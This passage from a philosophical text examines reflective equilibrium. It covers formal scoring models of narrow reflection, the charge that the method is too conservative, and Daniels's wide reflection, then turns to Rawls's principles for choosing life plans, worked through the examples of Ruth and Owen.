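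The obvious alternative is to use her three judgments as the principles. They fit her commitments almost perfectly (0.9944), but three principles with a content of four sentences have a systematicity of only 0.75, and Z is 0.9094. No other theory has a higher Z than s4, so she adopts s4.

Next she reconsiders her commitments. She keeps s1 and s3, which follow from the theory, and accepts s4, since doing so does not reduce faithfulness. She still has to decide whether to keep s2, her judgment that the bystander may flip the switch.

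| What she does with s2 | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 0.9375 | 1 | 1 | 0.9656 |
| Drops it and takes no view | 0.9944 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.9907 |
| Reverses it | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.9938 |

She reverses it and now thinks the bystander must not flip the switch. Compared with keeping s2, this raises account by 0.0625 and lowers faithfulness by the same amount, but account has more than five times the weight, so the total score rises. Her commitments are now exactly what s4 implies, so neither step changes anything further. She has reached the best-scoring state, and because of this exact match, Beisbart and colleagues call it a full equilibrium state.

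Oddly, under this scoring, reversing a judgment reduces faithfulness no more than dropping it does. As the last two rows of the table show, once she gives up s2 she scores higher by accepting its opposite. A real person who lost confidence in her judgment about the switch might have good reason to hold no view on it.

The result also depends on the weights. If account had more than two and a half times the weight of systematicity, she would have kept all three judgments and rejected s4. Freivogel chose these weights after searching for ones that would often lead to full equilibrium states. That is a sensible way to set up a simulation, but it isn't evidence that people ought to reason with these weights. Beisbart and colleagues use different weights in their examples: 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The woman still reverses her judgment about the switch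 with their weights, and her final score is again 0.9938.

The choice of sentences matters just as much. Most people think the bystander may flip the switch, and the example gives them no reason to change their minds, because s4 is the only general principle in the pool. If we added a version of the doctrine of double effect strong enough to imply s1, s2 and s3, the woman could adopt it as her only principle, keep all three judgments, reject s4 and get the maximum score of 1.

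### How often the steps reach the best state

Beisbart and colleagues tested the process on a pool of seven sentences, s1 to s7, with no subject matter. In their pool, s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6, while s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. In one case the person starts with s2, s3, s4 and s5, which are inconsistent because s2 rules out s4. She ends with s1 as her only principle and s2 reversed, since s1 accounts for her other three commitments. (From another starting point, two opposed theories tie for best.)

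They then ran 500 simulations with random initial commitments. Of these, 95% ended in a best-scoring state, and 75% of those were full equilibrium states, or about 71% of all the runs. In another 500 simulations, they returned to their four original starting points and varied the weights at random. This time 88% ended in a best-scoring state, and 65% of those were full equilibrium states, or about 57% of the runs.

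Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, compares the possible states to the squares of a chessboard. Someone who could see the whole board would compare about 2.5 million states in the seven-sentence example (1,163 possible theories times 2,186 sets of commitments). The person in the model sees only one row or column at a time, so a 95% success rate is impressive. But the simulations measure success by Z itself, so they show that the steps usually find the views Z ranks highest, without showing whether those views are good. The pool of sentences is also tiny, and each step still requires the person to consider every possible theory or every possible set of commitments, which nobody could do for a topic of realistic size. Beisbart and colleagues suggest a less demanding rule that would let her change at most one commitment at a time, which is closer to what Goodman described.

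### What the score does to a list of ends

In another of the paper's cases, the person gives up s7 because it doesn't follow from the theory that accounts for her other commitments, even though nothing contradicts it. Beisbart and colleagues report that the best-scoring states typically omit commitments with few connections to the rest. They consider this result plausible, but it is less plausible for final ends.

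We can see why by putting Ruth's four entries into a pool of their own. The view that only pleasant experience is worth having for its own sake implies that the other three entries are false, and each of those three implies that this view is false. There are no other implications. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, Ruth's first theory consists of her judgments about friendship, professional standing and time in wild places (Z = 0.878). She then rejects the view about pleasant experience (0.906). Her theory is still unsystematic because its three principles have so few consequences, so her score rises if she leaves one of them out of the theory (0.920), and again if she then drops the matching judgment (0.936). She removes a second one in the same way and ends up valuing just one of the three, with a score of 0.944. Which one she keeps depends on how ties are randomly broken. She would have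 scored exactly the same if she had accepted only the view about pleasant experience and rejected the other three entries.

Ruth never found a reason against valuing three things, but she dropped two of them because no principle connected the three. She may drop friendship, which she rated 9, and keep wild places, which she rated 4, because the model doesn't account for how firmly a person holds each commitment. Beisbart and colleagues say they left this out for simplicity and could easily add it.

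If the pool also contained a single principle from which all three judgments followed, Ruth would keep all three and score 0.996. It would have to be a real principle, not just the three judgments joined by "and". The model treats each sentence as a unit with no internal structure, so it can't distinguish the two, and whoever sets up the pool has to exclude such artificial principles by hand.

The weight on systematicity therefore favours people who value few things over people who value many. There may be grounds for expecting simple theories to do well in science, but someone who thinks friendship, knowledge and wild places are worth having for unrelated reasons will ask why the same should hold for ends, and she won't find an answer in the model. She could give systematicity a low weight, but then she would have less reason to revise anything.

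### What makes this reflection narrow

Beisbart and colleagues describe their model as one of narrow reflective equilibrium because it contains only commitments and theories, with no separate component for views about psychology, society or the nature of persons. The model isn't narrow in another respect, because narrow reflection is supposed to involve only small changes, whereas the person in the model compares every consistent theory she can build from the pool of sentences and may reverse a judgment she started with. But she considers only sentences and arguments that were there at the beginning.

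There are two ways to add background theories to the model. The first is to let them determine which sentences imply which others. Suppose the woman in the trolley example comes to believe, on general grounds, that it makes no moral difference whether someone's death is a means of saving others or a side effect. Given that belief, if the bystander may flip the switch, he may also push the man off the bridge. Her judgments about the two cases now conflict, though they didn't before. The second is to put the background theory into the pool as a fixed set of sentences that neither her commitments nor her principles may contradict.

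Freivogel concludes that the model goes far beyond completely narrow reflection, which is fair as a description of what it can represent. But in both versions, the background theory stays fixed while everything else adjusts to it, so the woman can't treat her judgments about the bridge and the switch as a reason to doubt her beliefs about means and side effects.

### Degrees of confidence

Dellsén's account in *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* does take confidence into consideration. He treats a person's judgments as credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and says that in equilibrium these must obey the rules of probability. He treats theories as claims the person accepts. Acceptance is all or nothing, and accepting a claim means having a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not it feels true. Values and goals are not true or false, but Dellsén notes that a person can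 have a credence in the claim that a goal is worth having.

An account of this kind has to say which claims a person in equilibrium accepts, given her credences. She might accept every claim in which her credence is at least, say, 0.75. Dellsén rejects this rule because her credence can fall below the threshold when she combines claims. If she has a credence of 0.8 in each of two independent claims, her credence that both are true is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. She would have to accept each claim but not the two together, which makes little sense if accepting them means using them as premises.

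On Dellsén's view, a person reflecting on a topic compares comprehensive theories, which answer every question she has about it. She is in equilibrium if her credences are coherent and everything she accepts follows from the one comprehensive theory she considers more probable than any other. What she accepts must therefore be consistent. Because she judges the theory as a whole, she can also reasonably accept a principle that has an implausible consequence.

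Accepting whole theories can lead a person to accept a claim about ends that he thinks is probably false. Suppose a man considers three complete accounts of what is worth having for its own sake. He gives a credence of 0.40 to the account on which only pleasure counts, 0.35 to one on which pleasure and friendship count, and 0.25 to one on which friendship and knowledge count. He accepts the first account because it is the most probable, and so accepts that friendship is not worth having for its own sake. Yet his credence that friendship is worth having for its own sake is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Dellsén allows for cases like this and does not ask the man to change his credences to match what he accepts. That may be tolerable if the man aims to understand value, which is the purpose Dellsén mainly has in mind, but accepting the first account in this way would be a poor reason for him to neglect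 his friends.

Dellsén describes only the final state and leaves open how anyone should reach it, while Beisbart and colleagues also specify the steps. His account has no counterpart to faithfulness, so initial views matter only through their effect on the person's final credences. It also gives simplicity no separate weight. Dellsén relies instead on work arguing that people with reasonable credences will usually find simpler and more unified theories more probable. Ruth could reasonably ask whether this holds for theories of what is worth having.

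### Whether people revise their principles

Both accounts describe idealised reasoners. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel tested actual people in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015). Their participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle about saving the most lives. They then considered a dilemma in which the great majority judged it wrong to act as the principle required. After that one case, participants endorsed the principle less strongly, and still did several hours later.

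These people revised their principles to fit their judgments, unlike the woman in the trolley example, who kept her principle and gave up her judgment of the case. They were recognisably doing half of reflective equilibrium, though a few hours is a short time for a change in someone's principles to last. However, in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, the order in which philosophers read cases affected which principle they endorsed afterwards. If people readily revise a principle to fit the case in front of them, whatever distorts their judgment of the case will also distort the principle.

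### Does the method only tidy up prejudices?

Since Peter Singer in 1974, critics have complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, summarises the charge as "garbage in – garbage out". A person can make her views consistent and connected by streamlining them, so the pursuit of coherence gives her little reason to change them substantially, even if they are prejudices.

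According to Beisbart and colleagues, this criticism is premature, because how conservative the method is depends on the weights. The trolley example supports them by showing that, with enough weight on faithfulness, the method doesn't even remove a contradiction. If we swap the weights on account and faithfulness, so that they are 0.10 and 0.55, the woman still adopts s4 as her principle and accepts it. But she also keeps her judgment that the bystander may flip the switch, which s4 contradicts, and no further step resolves the conflict.

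Freivogel tested the charge by comparing the model with two procedures that are conservative by design. In one, which he calls streamlining, the person finds the smallest set of principles that captures her initial commitments and then accepts exactly what those principles imply. In the other, she keeps her commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random. He ran the model on 11,250 set-ups, combining each of 225 sets of implications with 25 sets of initial commitments and two sets of weights. He measured how far the final commitments were from the initial ones, how often inconsistencies remained, and how simple the resulting theories were.

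With one of the two sets of weights, the model did worse than streamlining at moving people away from their starting points, worse than the other procedure at removing inconsistencies, and about as well as streamlining on simplicity. With the other set, it did better on all three. The weights that performed well were generally high for account and systematicity. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative, but his results support only the weaker claim that it need not be. A person who cares a great deal about preserving her initial views can do so with the same method. Moving far from a starting point is only an improvement if the starting point was bad. The woman who reversed her judgment about the switch moved further than someone who kept it, and many people would say she made a mistake.

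We also learn little from these simulations about prejudices that already fit together. Suppose a man holds that the suffering of foreigners doesn't matter, and accepts everything in the pool that follows from this, including that his country owes nothing to flood victims abroad and may dump its waste in their rivers. These are his only commitments. He can take the first as his single principle. Account, systematicity and faithfulness are then all 1, so Z is 1 whatever the weights, and he stops without changing his mind about anything. A man with the same prejudice who also felt that one drowned foreign child was a terrible loss might be led to revise it, but narrow reflection can correct a prejudice only when it conflicts with the person's other commitments.

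In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply to critics who want a strong filter on the starting judgments. They argue that the method does better to assess distorted judgments along the way, and that the critics concentrate on the starting point and overlook the method's holistic and social side. This is a good defence of reflective equilibrium as a whole, but it doesn't help the narrow version, in which the man can assess his judgments only against one another. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* is more doubtful about the method in general. It argues that, whether or not the method is conservative, we cannot count on the pressure towards equilibrium to change theories across philosophy. The man is under no such pressure. To change his mind, he would need to encounter something not yet among his commitments, such as evidence about what the flood victims go through,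 or an argument that where people were born has no bearing on whether their pain matters.

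## Wide reflection and what it adds

Narrow reflection left the man with the prejudice where he started, because he could test his views only against one another. Rawls thought moral philosophy should be concerned with wide reflection instead. In wide reflection, as he described it in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice*, a person considers every account of her sense of justice that she could plausibly adjust her judgments to fit, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments. He introduced the names "narrow" and "wide" in a 1974 lecture, *The Independence of Moral Theory*.

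### What a person takes into account

When Ruth reflects widely on her four entries, she looks for principles that she didn't start with. One rival principle is that a thing is worth having if she would still want it after learning all the facts about it. Another is that several unrelated things are worth having and nothing further explains why. She may revise any of her judgments to fit a principle that appeals to her, and may form new judgments on matters she had never thought about.

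Rawls compared a few whole theories and asked readers to choose between them. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, would also let a person combine the parts of each theory she finds most attractive. Ruth could then accept a theory that explains most of her judgments without giving up a deep conviction just because it doesn't fit.

Ruth also considers arguments for and against each principle, including thought experiments. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. If only pleasant experience is worth having for its own sake, she should be willing to spend her life in the machine. If she thinks that would be a bad life, she has a reason to doubt an entry she rated 7. A defender of the entry can reply that Ruth is merely attached to the life she has. To test this reply, she can imagine learning that she has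 been in the machine all along and ask whether she would want to leave.

Wide reflection also adds what Daniels called justificatory devices, such as Rawls's original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they appeal because a person may be surer of the conditions under which someone should choose principles than of any particular principle. The original position won't help Ruth, because in it she wouldn't know her own ends. A better device might be an imaginary adviser who knows every fact about both lives open to her and wants the best for her. This helps only if she trusts the adviser's verdict more than her own. If she gives the adviser her own tastes, the two verdicts may agree.

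Finally, wide reflection adds background theories. Suppose Ruth reads a psychological theory on which people seek professional standing mainly because they dread being ignored. She can now ask whether she would still care about standing if her friends gave her enough attention, though the theory doesn't address whether standing is worth having. Knight quotes Michael DePaul's reason for including such theories, which is that a person would be irrational to keep a moral theory that fits all her moral beliefs if she knew that it conflicted with non-moral beliefs she finds more compelling.

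The man with the prejudice would have to do all this too. He might not change his mind, but he could no longer avoid the question by consulting only views he already held.

### Daniels's three sets of beliefs

Daniels gave the distinction its usual form in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979). As Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, explains, Daniels sought coherence among three sets of beliefs held by one person:

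- (a) her considered moral judgments
- (b) a set of moral principles
- (c) the relevant background theories

A person can begin with her judgments, principles or background theories and move between them in any order. Narrow equilibrium involves only the judgments and the principles that systematise them economically. The background theories may themselves be moral. Holmgren (1989), in *The Wide and Narrow of Reflective Equilibrium*, points out that nothing in Daniels's writings suggests otherwise, so he was not trying to derive values from facts.

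Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, argues that Daniels changed the subject. In the 1974 lecture, Rawls presented the moral theorist as an observer who studies "an aspect of human psychology", the structure of people's moral sensibility. Narrow and wide equilibrium are both states people might reach in such a study, differing only in how many alternatives and arguments people have considered. Mikhail grants that Daniels's definitions are faithful as far as they go, but he accuses Daniels of "a terminological sleight of hand" for then stipulating that wide equilibrium is not about human psychology at all and using this to reject Rawls's comparison between moral theory and linguistics.

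Daniels had a reason for it. In Holmgren's summary, he thought that narrow equilibrium might be suitable for describing people's moral sensibilities, but that the real task of moral theory is to justify theories and decide between competing ones. Mikhail seems right about what Rawls wrote in 1974, but Daniels's question is closer to Ruth's. An accurate description of her sensibility might show that she values professional standing a great deal, but she already knew that and wants to know whether she should continue to. The two questions may be closer than they look, however, because Mikhail argues that in Rawls's theory one set of principles can both describe a person's sense of justice and be justified.

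### When a background theory adds support

A background theory is supposed to give a person a reason for her principles beyond their fit with her judgments. It can't do that if she believes the theory only because of those same judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a case about justice.

Suppose a man is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a sufficiency principle, on which justice requires this. He then supports the principle with two background theories. Luck egalitarianism holds that nobody should be badly off through no genuine choice of their own. Hard determinism holds that prior causes fix everything people do, so nobody is responsible for their choices. If both are true, nobody is badly off through a genuine choice, so nobody should be badly off, and the sufficiency principle follows. But the only reason he can give for accepting hard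 determinism is that nobody should be very badly off.

The theories add no support for the principle, because without his original conviction he would have no reason to accept hard determinism, and luck egalitarianism alone lets people be very badly off if they chose badly. As a rough illustration, if he would otherwise be undecided about the principle, his odds would start at 1 to 1, and his conviction might double them to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Someone who accepted both theories on independent grounds, perhaps after studying the brain, might reasonably double the odds again to 4 to 1, or 80%. This man should stay at 67%, because going up to 80% would count his conviction twice.

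Daniels's remedy is the independence constraint. The background theories must support the principles on grounds "to some degree independent" of how well the principles match the considered judgments. Otherwise the wide equilibrium supports the principles no better than a narrow one would.

D. W. Haslett objected that a person could get around the constraint by holding back some of her judgments while she fits principles to the rest. She could then use the held-back judgments to support a background theory and claim that this support is independent. Knight replies that the constraint only forbids using the same judgment to support both the principles and the theories. A judgment that supports the principles can't also be used to support the theories, so she gains nothing by holding it back.

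This answers the charge of double counting, but some judgments bear on both a principle and a background theory. Ruth may judge that a man whose friends secretly mock him is worse off even if he never finds out. Her judgment supports the principle that more than experience matters, and it also supports a theory of persons on which their interests extend beyond what they feel. If she may use it only once, the constraint doesn't determine which of the two it should support. Daniels's phrase "to some degree" suggests a more workable rule. She can use the judgment to support both, as long as she has other grounds for the theory and counts only those grounds as additional support for the principle.

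DePaul thought the constraint unnecessary, because someone who made up her background beliefs to suit her moral judgments would not be following the method. But few people do this deliberately, and Daniels also worried that a principle could fit a person's judgments by accident. For example, "Only what takes effort is worth having" fits Ruth's views on friendship, professional standing and wild places, since all three take effort. Scientists tell a law from a coincidence partly by asking whether the rest of their theory would lead them to expect it, and Daniels wanted to use background theories to test moral principles in the same way. DePaul answered that a person could detect accidental principles just by considering enough cases. Ruth, for instance, thinks a chance meeting with an old friend is well worth having, though it takes no effort.

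Holmgren favours combining the two tests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and this seems the better policy for final ends. Ruth can invent as many cases as she likes, but many of her verdicts will come from the same few attachments, so she may learn little more from a hundred cases than from ten. A theory that explained why effort should or shouldn't matter could draw on evidence from outside her own preferences.

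### How facts upset an equilibrium

Facts affect even narrow reflection. A principle implies a verdict about a case only when combined with a description of the case, so a new fact can change the verdict and make it conflict with a judgment it used to match. Brun, Betz and Beisbart report that Manuel Cordes develops this point with the example of double jeopardy, the rule that a court may not try someone again for a crime of which another court has acquitted them.

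In England the rule against double jeopardy was once absolute, and it protected people from repeated prosecution. Then cases arose in which it seemed to protect the guilty. William Dunlop, whom a court had acquitted in 1991 of murdering Julie Hogg, later admitted the killing several times. Advances in DNA testing made the problem more widespread. A blood sample from the early 1980s might have been useless at trial, but ten years later a laboratory could use it to show with near certainty that the acquitted man had been at the scene. Under the rule he still had to stay free, which many people now judged unjust. Parliament resolved the conflict in the Criminal Justice Act 2003 by allowing retrials for serious offences when there is new and compelling evidence.

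The rule depends only on whether there has been an acquittal, whereas a person judging the case can respond to anything she learns about it. The same news will therefore often affect principles and judgments differently. Sometimes only the principle's verdict changes. Suppose Ruth adopts the principle that time in untouched nature is worth having for its own sake, then learns that foresters planted her favourite valley eighty years ago. The principle no longer covers the valley, but she values her time there as much as ever. She can drop "untouched" from the principle, or decide that she has been sentimental about a plantation.

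Cordes also argues that moral beliefs can sometimes support a factual one. If the evidence doesn't settle whether determinism is true, a person may adopt whichever answer makes her moral beliefs fit together better. This is risky when she is thinking about her own ends. Ruth might believe that her clients would suffer if she worked less, chiefly because that would justify the hours she has already worked. Even if she may hold such a belief, she would break the independence constraint, as the hard determinist did in the earlier example, if she cited it as further support for the view that led her to adopt it.

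### Revision or conversion

DePaul describes two versions of the method, which differ in how far a person may move from her starting point. In the conservative version, she revises judgments only to remove incoherence, and the strength of her initial commitments determines which ones she gives up. Once she had listed those commitments, he says, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. The formal model of narrow reflection is more or less such a machine, except that it ignores strength. In the radical version, she changes a judgment wherever reflection suggests that she should, however strongly she first held it. She might read Marx or Nietzsche and end with an outlook that has almost nothing in common with her old one.

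In the radical version, experiences count as well as arguments. Knight gives the example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. The film contains no philosophy, but it may correct for the narrow range of experiences that formed his views. Knight even requires people to seek out any available activities that might offset their biases. For Ruth, this might mean spending time with people who have never had a profession, or with someone who gave one up and regretted it.

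Catherine Elgin gives initial commitments more weight. She holds that those with some initial plausibility have "a presumption in their favor", and that people should not abandon them without a reason. Otherwise people could make their views coherent by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. New considerations can still dislodge old commitments, so Elgin does not rule out large changes.

The presumption is meant to keep people from giving up a commitment without a reason, as can happen in a conversion. Ruth might, for example, join a community that teaches that all private attachments are selfish. After six months the doctrine seems to her to explain everything, and she no longer thinks friendship worth having. Her new views are coherent, and on the radical version her earlier rating of friendship at 9 doesn't count against them. Elgin would ask what reason she found for giving it up. If Ruth can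 point only to the coherence of her new outlook, she has just stopped paying attention to something she used to know. But the same presumption would also protect the doctrine for someone who was brought up in the community and so started with it.

DePaul is right that a person's first opinions may be thoroughly mistaken, and a method for choosing ends would be of little use if it could never lead her to that conclusion. But his version needs some way to distinguish insight from infatuation. The signs of an unreliable judgment apply to later judgments as much as to first ones. If Ruth's new conviction fades after a month away from the community, or if she reached it when she was exhausted and had heard only one side, she should distrust it for the same reasons she distrusted her view of professional standing in the week of the vote.

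### A full application

Philosophers often say that they use reflective equilibrium but rarely show the steps. Tanja Rechnitzer's dissertation, *Applying reflective equilibrium* (2018), gives this as one reason the method is hard to evaluate. The book that grew out of it, *Applying Reflective Equilibrium*, works through a complete case and records each adjustment. Her subject is the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious threats even before science has established them.

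She begins by setting out her initial commitments about precaution, the theoretical virtues she wants in a principle, the relevant background, and some candidate principles. She then alternates between choosing or improving a principle and adjusting her commitments to fit it, much as the person in the formal model does. One of her running examples is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight.

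Rechnitzer's first candidates come from two well-known documents, the Rio Declaration of 1992 and a statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread. The Wingspread version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established the causes. Rechnitzer assesses how well each version accounts for her commitments, then goes back and adds commitments about what counts as a threat, how much anyone needs to know about it, and which measures are precautionary. She uses these new commitments to formulate a candidate of her own.

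In the second phase she compares her candidate with principles from the literature, and eventually moves to one based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The third phase takes up the idea that some values are incommensurable with others, by which she means that one value has absolute priority over another, perhaps above a certain threshold. This leads her to a maximin principle based on rights, which she then compares with a second rights-based principle. She started with a general call for caution about any harm to health or the environment, and finished by defending a principle on which people's rights determine which threats take priority.

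A fixed pool of sentences could not represent this process, because Rechnitzer invented several of the candidate principles in response to problems with earlier ones, and her stock of commitments grew as she went. She concludes that the method can be applied and that it constrained what she could justify. Her case study is good evidence that a careful person can carry out wide reflection on a difficult topic. It is weaker evidence about where the constraints came from, since she chose the theoretical virtues and judged for herself how well each principle met them. She also took a dissertation and a book to examine one principle about risk, while Ruth has a broader question and must fit her reflection around a job.

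### When to stop

Rawls knew that nobody could complete wide reflection as he had defined it. He doubted whether the idea of "all possible descriptions" of a person's sense of justice makes sense, and added that no one could examine them all anyway. He thought the most we can do is study the conceptions known from the tradition of moral philosophy and any others that occur to us. His book compares justice as fairness with a few familiar rivals, and he claimed only that this brought him closer to the ideal.

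Cunningham concludes from Rawls's remarks that justification has to be a social activity, because no individual could consider enough on her own. Talking to others is good practical advice, since a friend who disagrees with Ruth can raise in ten minutes an objection she might not have found in a year. But a group can't examine every possible view either, so Ruth still wouldn't know when she had considered enough.

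Under Michael Schmidt's minimal definition of the method, as Brun, Betz and Beisbart summarise it, a person should search as widely as possible and then identify the most plausible system of beliefs within the limits of her time and resources. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much time she should spend. If another month of reading would take Ruth 40 hours, and she thinks it has a 5% chance of improving her decision, it is worth the time only if the improvement would be worth more than 800 hours to her (40 ÷ 0.05). But she has to judge that value by her present ends, which the reading might change. An ambitious lawyer, for example, might put no value on discovering that ambition is a mistake.

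Her own record of revisions can give her some guidance. Suppose the first five unfamiliar views she studied led her to change three judgments, the next five led her to change one, and the next five none. Further search is then less likely to change much, provided the later views were really different. If the last five were all written by defenders of pleasure, her judgments may have stayed the same only because she had met nothing new, so she should look first for the serious views furthest from her own.

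How much Ruth needs to reflect also depends on what she plans to do with the answer. She can cut her hours for a year and go back if it was a mistake, so she can act on fairly narrow reflection and treat the year as part of her inquiry. Someone about to take religious vows, or to decide against having children at an age when she can't reconsider, has reason to search much longer. Both can stop reflecting to act while still treating their conclusions as open.

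### Does wide reflection rule anything out?

Singer called wide reflection "close to vacuous" because it can accommodate almost any objection. Joseph Raz argued that it is not a method in moral philosophy, because it only returns us to ordinary philosophical argument about which theories and ways of arguing are good.

T. M. Scanlon accepts most of this charge. In a reply quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he says that the search for wide equilibrium does let in what might have seemed to be rival methods. But he holds that it is incompatible with singling out a class of judgments or principles in advance as already justified on some other basis, or with leaving a class of considered judgments out of the process.

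Scanlon's conditions exclude very few conclusions and mainly restrict how a person may reach them. Suppose a woman believes that a sacred text settles every question about how to live. If she treats the text as beyond question from the start, she violates the first condition. But if she examines the alternatives, weighs the arguments, and concludes that she should defer to the text on everything, she has followed the method and holds the same view. The only difference is that she must be prepared to reconsider, which may be hard for someone who sincerely defers to a text. Similarly, the second condition forbids Singer to throw out our reactions to close-range violence before reflection begins, but he can throw them all out once he has considered them.

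Restrictions of this kind can still affect the answer. Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, and a desire counts as rational if it survives. Suppose Ruth's desire to be remembered after her death survives any number of such sessions and so passes Brandt's test. In wide reflection she would still have to ask whether being remembered is worth wanting, and she might decide that it isn't. The two procedures can lead to different conclusions about the same desire, so wide reflection is not vacuous. They would lead to the same conclusion if she adopted Brandt's test as one of her background theories, but she would first have to find it more credible than the judgments it overrules.

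Raz is nevertheless right that Ruth can't learn from the general method which arguments are good. The method requires her to consider the experience machine, but it doesn't determine whether her reluctance to enter it reflects what she values or only a dislike of change. She gets more guidance if she adds criteria of her own, as Rechnitzer did in listing the virtues a precautionary principle should have. Ruth will need a reason to think that each criterion she adds suits a theory of what is worth having.

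## Settling final ends when means-end reasoning gives no answer

Ruth's judgments contradicted one another, so she had to give some up. Final ends can also conflict when none of the judgments behind them is mistaken, because a person has too little time or money to pursue them all. Owen, a biologist, wants to be a close friend to a few people, to make a scientific discovery, and to help strangers wherever they live. He thinks each is worth pursuing for its own sake. He has three job offers. One is a research post in a distant city, where he would study how bats tolerate viruses. Another is with an agency that runs vaccination campaigns and would send him abroad for eight months of the year. The third is a teaching job at a small college in the town where his friends live, with a little time for research.

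### Counting the aims a plan achieves

Rawls holds that a person's good depends on which plan of life is rational for him. A rational plan must satisfy certain principles of rational choice, and it must be the one he would choose from the plans that satisfy them, after careful thought and with full knowledge of the facts. Rawls introduces three of these principles through short-term choices, such as planning a holiday.

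The principle of effective means is that a person should achieve a given aim using the least means, or achieve as much of it as possible with the means available. If Owen sets aside 4,000 a year to protect strangers from disease, he should give it to the programme that protects the most people. The principle of inclusiveness is that a person should prefer a plan that would achieve everything another would and something more. A traveller who can do in Paris everything she wanted to do in Rome, and other things besides, should go to Paris. The principle of greater likelihood is that a person should prefer a plan that gives some aims a better chance and none a worse one.

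These principles can eliminate some options. If a second laboratory offered Owen the same research at the same pay in a city where one of his friends lives, he should prefer it to the first. But they don't rank his three actual offers, because each would achieve something the others would not. Rawls says the principles generally leave a "maximal class" of plans, each better than any plan outside the class but neither better nor worse than the others in it.

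He calls them counting principles because people apply them by more or less counting the aims each plan achieves, however they are inclined to describe those aims. The count therefore depends on wording. If Owen lists friendship as a single aim, the college achieves one of his three aims in full, but if he lists each of his four friends separately, the same job achieves four out of six.

He could instead rate from 0 to 10 how well each job serves each end.

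| Job | Friendship | Science | Strangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research post | 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Vaccination agency | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| College | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

The college wins narrowly if the three ends count equally. If science counts double, the research post wins with 24, against 20 for the college and 16 for the agency. If strangers count double, the agency wins with 23, against 19 for the college and 18 for the research post. As with the choice between income and free time, Owen can't get the weights from the calculation. Rawls makes the same point about the general advice to take the course most likely to realise one's most important aims, since each person still has to judge how important his aims are.

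The principle of inclusiveness is more controversial when applied to a whole life, because the plan a person follows affects which desires he will come to have. The principle favours the plan that develops more interests, provided he is equally likely to satisfy them. Someone might object that a person misses nothing if he never acquires an interest. Rawls answers that happiness depends partly on the proportion of a person's aims that he achieves, and that a more inclusive plan tends to raise it. If Owen expects to achieve two of his four aims and adds a fifth that he is sure to achieve, the proportion rises from 50% to 60%. But this argument supports adding trivial aims, such as owning a hat, just as well. Rawls also appeals to what he calls the Aristotelian Principle, the psychological claim that people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities become more developed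 or complex. This is a better answer, though it applies only to people who do enjoy using their abilities in this way.

### Choosing with full information

When the counting principles give no answer, Rawls relies on deliberative rationality, an idea he adapts from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. A plan is objectively rational for a person if he would choose it after imagining living out each plan, knowing all the relevant facts and making no mistakes in reasoning or about what he really wants. Since nobody knows all the relevant facts, Rawls also calls a plan subjectively rational if the person has done the best he can with the information he has. If Owen takes the research post after careful thought and the laboratory unexpectedly closes, his choice was unlucky but still subjectively rational.

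Rawls adds practical advice. Owen should keep his options open while he is unsure what he will want, and he should not care less about a later part of his life merely because it is later. He may settle for a satisfactory plan if looking for the best one would take more effort than it was worth.

Owen can also criticise his desires to find out how much he wants each end. Some aims are impossible, such as proving that pi is an algebraic number. Some desires depend on false beliefs, and others come from accidental associations or from an overreaction to earlier hardship. Suppose Owen's scientific ambition dates from the year a teacher told his parents that he was slow. Once he realises this, the ambition may weaken, and he may find that he wants the other ends more. But Rawls doesn't treat a bad origin as decisive. The ambition is still perfectly rational if it fits into a rational plan and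 helps that plan succeed.

Here Owen is finding out what he would want most if he knew enough. In reflective equilibrium he would be working out what is worth wanting, and he could conclude that one of his strong, well-informed desires was a mistake. An example from Rawls shows how much the two can differ. He imagines a man with unusual mathematical talent whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If this is the man's nature and nobody can change it, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him. Many people would judge that the man's life lacks most of what makes a life good, and in wide reflection they could treat that judgment as a reason to doubt Rawls's definition of a person's good.

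Rawls does use such judgments of value to help us decide whether to accept his account of goodness. He checks the account against our convictions in reflective equilibrium, and he expects that the things people commonly regard as good, such as friendship and knowledge, will have a large place in rational plans. But a person who applies the account to his own life considers only his informed desires.

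### Working out what an end involves

Several philosophers have rejected the assumption that a person's ends are fixed before he starts to deliberate. Aurel Kolnai challenged Aristotle's remark about means in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). He argued that people usually have to weigh ends when they choose means, because any means will affect other things they care about. A man who rejects fraud, even though it is the fastest way to get rich, has decided that honesty matters more to him than speed. Similarly, Owen can't choose a route to a discovery without deciding how much he is willing to let it harm his friendships.

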